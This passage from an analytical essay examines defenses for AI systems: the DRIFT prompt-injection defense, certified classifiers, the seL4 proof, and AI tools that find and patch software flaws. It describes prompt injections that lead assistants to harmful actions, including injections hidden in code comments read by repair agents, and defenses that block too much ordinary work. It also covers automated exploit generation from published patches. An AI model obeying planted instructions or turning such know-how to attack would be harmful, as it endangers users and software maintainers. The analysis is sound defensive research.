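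DRIFT's fixed purpose is the most likely explanation. A component that checks whether an action fits the user's wishes will approve a harmful action when the user wants harm. A more capable model in that role might only recognize the user's wishes more accurately. Frequent updates would not help either if they only targeted planted instructions. No experiment varied DRIFT's purpose alone, but the system's design makes this explanation stronger than it was for Go programs or image classifiers.

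The obvious remedy is to add a separate defense against jailbreaks. Each defense would still have a fixed purpose, and together they would cover more. Needing a second defense counts against relying on one narrow service for everything, but not against using many, provided someone notices which purposes none of them serves.

DRIFT also struggled with tasks that its developers might not have expected, even though it lets a model revise the rules during a task. With DRIFT, the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell only from 89.7% to 86.6% on AgentDojo, but from 73.3% to 28.3% on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. Attack success on AgentDyn also fell, from 33.0% to 2.1%. However, *AgentDyn* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports the same pattern with several defenses on GPT-4o and attributes many of the low attack rates to defenses that block too much.

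### Certified classifiers and a verified kernel

Other static defenses come with mathematical guarantees. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label is correct, no change to the image smaller than a certain size can make the classifier wrong. The size is

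R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R is the radius within which the label cannot change, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326, so R is about 1.16. The formula works because the noise distributions around two nearby images overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the original label is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This lower bound is about 88% at a distance of 0.58 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where another label could become the most likely.

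In practice, the defender estimates a lower limit for p from many samples, so each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. Otherwise the guarantee holds against every attacker, however much computing power they have, but only for changes within the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing each by 8/255, the limit in most of the image tests described earlier, moves the image by about 1.74, which is outside the radius of 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes images harder to classify, which lowers p. If the classifier mislabels the original image, the certificate applies to the wrong label.

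The seL4 kernel, which Drexler cites, has a different kind of guarantee. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls each program's access to memory and hardware. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof assumed that the hardware, compiler, start-up code and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

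The seL4 proof rules out classes of programming errors in the kernel, including errors that nobody has thought of. It does not cover secrets that leak through differences in how long a processor takes to do something. The Spectre flaws, announced in 2018, leak data in this way. They did not invalidate any step of the proof, but a system running seL4 on an affected processor could still leak data. The proof also does not cover an operator who gives a malicious program permission to read a file, because allowing the read would then be correct behavior for the kernel.

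### How much a defender can specify

Developers can correct a mistake in how a defense enforces its policy, such as the one in CaMeL's data tracking, and can sometimes prove that no similar mistake remains. But if an attack causes harm without breaking any rule in the policy, better enforcement won't stop it, and someone has to recognize the harm and write another rule. Adaptive attackers will look for both kinds of weakness, but a formal proof can rule out only the first.

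It is easiest to write a policy that covers enough when a few recognizable actions cause most of the harm. A bank can require approval for every payment to a new account without listing the tricks that might lead an assistant to make one. A power station could have a rule that a valve opens only when two sensors agree and a named engineer consents. Such rules hold against attacks that nobody has imagined, which no detector trained on examples is guaranteed to do. They also suit the part of Drexler's plan that would limit what an untrusted system can physically do.

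Writing a policy is much harder when the harm depends on meaning or context. An assistant can recommend a hotel honestly or because of a planted instruction, and it uses the same tools in both cases. Policies also have to fit the tools they control. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a recent comparison of defenses, left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks, partly because CaMeL's policies are specific to the benchmark they were written for. A service that protected a whole society would need rules for tools that do not exist yet, and people or other AI systems would have to keep writing them.

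Strict rules may hinder more capable models less, as happened with multi-CaMeL, because these models are better at planning for situations they cannot see. They could also help people find missing rules by simulating attacks. But an attacker could use equally capable models to search for harm that the existing rules allow, and no one can prove that the rules cover everything people care about.

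## AI systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities

A written policy offers little protection if an attacker can take control of the software that enforces it. AI systems can now search ordinary software for flaws that would allow this, and write repairs. They are the closest current example of the services Drexler describes, because they have a narrow defensive task, can use a great deal of computation on it, and change the program they protect with each repair.

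### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program might reserve space for a 100-character name and then copy in a longer one, which overwrites the data next to it.

A repair system first searches for such flaws. It may use a fuzzer, which runs the program on huge numbers of varied inputs, or a language model that reads the code and suggests where a flaw might be. The system then tries to reproduce the flaw by building an input that triggers it, such as a name long enough to crash the program. Next it writes a patch, a change to the code that should remove the flaw. To test the patch, it rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer causes a crash, and runs the project's tests to see whether everything else still works. If a test fails, the system usually tries another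 patch. Once a patch passes, the program's maintainers can release a new version for users to install.

A reproducible crash is strong evidence of a flaw in the program. A filter that looks for planted instructions has no comparable test, because the same sentence can be harmless in one document and an attack in another.

Outside competitions, people still make many of the decisions. Google's CodeMender confirms a flaw by attacking a copy of the program in an isolated environment, then writes a patch and has a model check it. But a person must approve each change before it enters the code, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also leaves people to choose which findings to investigate and which changes to apply. Anthropic has security firms reproduce most flaws before it reports them, and the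 maintainers then decide what to do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of AI systems finding and repairing vulnerabilities without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, the teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

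*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design. For the scored tasks, the organizers put 63 flaws into 24 open-source projects written in C or Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that language models could not have seen them in training. In some tasks, the flaw could be anywhere in the program, while in others it was in a recent change. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A patch earned more points than proof of a flaw, and late or inaccurate submissions earned less.

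*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task here means any single success, whether a patch, a proof of a flaw, a correct assessment of a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they patched, though this includes the cost of several teams working on the same flaw.

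The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 such flaws and patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs to see what the language models had added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. The language models helped most when the task pointed to a recent change, or when an input had to follow a complicated format that the model could work out from the code.

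Reliability influenced the scores more than skill at finding flaws. Compiling one large program took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two leading systems failing partway through. The winning system, Atlantis, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because it kept working until the end.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Even for the two highest-scoring teams, experts judged 16% and 21% of submitted patches to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching programs and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one program and 26 of 57 from the other.

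Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open, and one patch created a new memory leak. An incomplete patch can be worse than none if it shows attackers where to look. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, run a fuzzer on the patched program, or have a language model review the patch.

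One program contained the same mistake in five places, and three systems recognized the pattern and so patched instances they had not managed to trigger.

In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven systems from the competition remained largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The researchers adapted Atlantis to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects.

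### Reported, confirmed, patched and installed

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now run much larger programs, but their headline figures measure different things. A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, a confirmed flaw may have no patch, and a patch protects only those who install it.

Google's Big Sleep searches for flaws, while CodeMender also repairs them. According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google said that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite and thwarted attempts to exploit it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that 72 CodeMender fixes have been contributed to open-source projects under human oversight. CodeMender became available to customers as a preview in July 2026 and was still a preview in November.

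Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

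| Stage in Anthropic's open-source search | High and critical severity, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,094 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 75 | 629 |

Some maintainers asked for unreviewed reports, so not every stage is strictly a subset of the one before. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94% of the flaws they had examined. They gave priority to the most serious ones, so this rate may not hold for the roughly 31,600 suspected flaws they had yet to review.

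In May, Anthropic expected many more patches as its usual 90-day deadlines approached. By November there were more, but they covered only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported. Anthropic's separate public ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which makes the program look worse than it is, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Its evidence from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, is more damaging. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends findings without human review.

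Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the figures came from 33 organizations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches so far. One patch can fix several flaws, so these totals don't show what share of the flaws was repaired.

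OpenAI's Daybreak program includes Codex Security, which had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June 2026. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automated checks had marked over 500,000 as fixed. The larger figure is less reliable because it depends on software to determine both that a problem existed and that it was fixed. Daybreak also pays security researchers to help open-source maintainers. In the first week, the researchers identified 51 issues in 19 projects, and maintainers soon fixed 19 of the issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

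None of these totals measures how many computers run the repaired software. The closest figures come from organizations that repair their own systems, since they can install a patch as soon as it is ready. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### Advantages for the defender

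Defenders can begin before attackers have equally capable models. Drexler's argument depends on the same kind of preparation at a larger scale. Glasswing's partners had this head start, but in May Anthropic expected other companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

A company can also give its repair system the source code, which outsiders may not have. Open-source software offers no such advantage, and a company can lose it if its code is stolen. Mandiant, Google's security firm, used its own AI tool during an investigation into stolen company code and verified over 100 serious flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). Whoever had the stolen code could have run a similar search.

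A more lasting advantage is that any one version of a program is finite, so defenders could in principle remove every flaw in it. An attacker can reword a planted instruction without limit, but a correct patch blocks every input that depends on the flaw it removes. Programs change, and new code brings new flaws, but developers can have AI systems check each change before releasing it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the language models were especially useful for checking changes.

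More capable models also find more flaws. According to Anthropic, when Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, it discovered 271 vulnerabilities, all of which it fixed. Its earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth as many. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole difference. But both models were used to find vulnerabilities, so a fixed purpose did not prevent a large improvement.

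### Advantages for the attacker

A model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it is skilled at both finding and exploiting flaws.

An attacker may also need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender repairs 90. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the remaining 10, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The defender would have to repair 99 flaws to lower that chance to 20%.

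Defenders are better off when an attack requires several flaws. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* describes an Anthropic test in which an unreleased model had to combine four flaws to get through the layers of protection in Google's Chrome browser. Suppose an attack needs one flaw in each of four layers, and the attacker has a 20% chance of success with any given flaw. If each layer has ten flaws left, the attack succeeds about 63% of the time. If each has one left, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Real layers are less independent than this calculation assumes, and the test also shows that AI can combine flaws across layers. Even so, fixing only some of the flaws helps much more when software has several layers.

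If attackers and defenders use similar models, the defender's repairs may remove many of the flaws the attacker would have found. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so separate searches sometimes find the same flaws. This overlap also makes delays in repair more dangerous, because the attacker is more likely to find a flaw before it is fixed.

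### How long repairs take

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. This average can only include patched flaws, and most were still unpatched, so the true delay is probably longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

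Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster in their own code. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these users not having to work through volunteers.

Publishing a patch creates a danger for everyone who has not installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found an attacker's system that compared the code, wrote an exploit and ran it with no person involved. The system's server also held data from victims. After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations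 was under way, and it probably also used language models.

These attack times should be compared with the time users take to install a patch, rather than the two weeks it takes to write one, because most of the writing happens before the public knows about the flaw. Anthropic warns that installation often takes a long time, but gives no average.

Anthropic has responded by shortening its normal disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The old deadline was based on the assumptions that people worked at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and Anthropic says that "neither assumption holds today". It will also wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. This gives users some time, but it does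 not stop attackers who can work from the patch alone.

Shorter deadlines will also put more pressure on maintainers. If AI systems installed their own patches, much of the delay would disappear, but the error rates in the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that many of those patches would be wrong. For critical infrastructure, where a faulty update might cause an accident, Anthropic plans to agree on a separate timetable with the supplier. A power station may therefore remain exposed for longer than a web browser, even though an attack on it could do more harm.

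### Flaws that nobody has found

A large number of repairs does not show that few flaws remain, because the software may have had many to begin with.

Having two teams search the same program separately gives an estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. If each team finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each has found half of the other's flaws. This suggests that each team finds about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. Together the teams have found 150, which leaves about 50. But teams that use similar models will tend to miss the same flaws, so the estimate will usually be too low.

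The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge knew there were 63 planted flaws. Seven systems working on the same programs missed nine of them. Nobody knows how many natural flaws the systems also missed.

### General models and attacks on the repair system

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its security model, keeps the general intelligence of GPT-5.5. Their success doesn't show whether a model with no other abilities could find and repair flaws equally well, because none of these programs made that comparison. Trail of Bits took second place in the AI Cyber Challenge by dividing the work into small, well-defined steps, and it didn't use the most advanced reasoning models. But it still used general language models, and some rival systems had broken down.

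There is also little evidence about how well repair systems would withstand attacks. A comment in the code that a system reads could contain a prompt injection, and the system may have permission to run programs and change files. Google has added isolated environments to CodeMender, and human checks before it writes files or runs commands, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026). These precautions limit the damage a misled system could do, but they aren't evidence of how easily it can be misled.

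The AI Cyber Challenge awarded no points for attacking another team's system, but a large, ordinary program was probably enough to make some of the systems fail, and an attacker could write one deliberately. The organizers also planted several backdoors (hidden ways into a program). Simple patching programs could remove some that carried an obvious label, but no system patched one that the organizers had disguised. A stronger test would let attackers study a particular repair system and then write code to defeat it.
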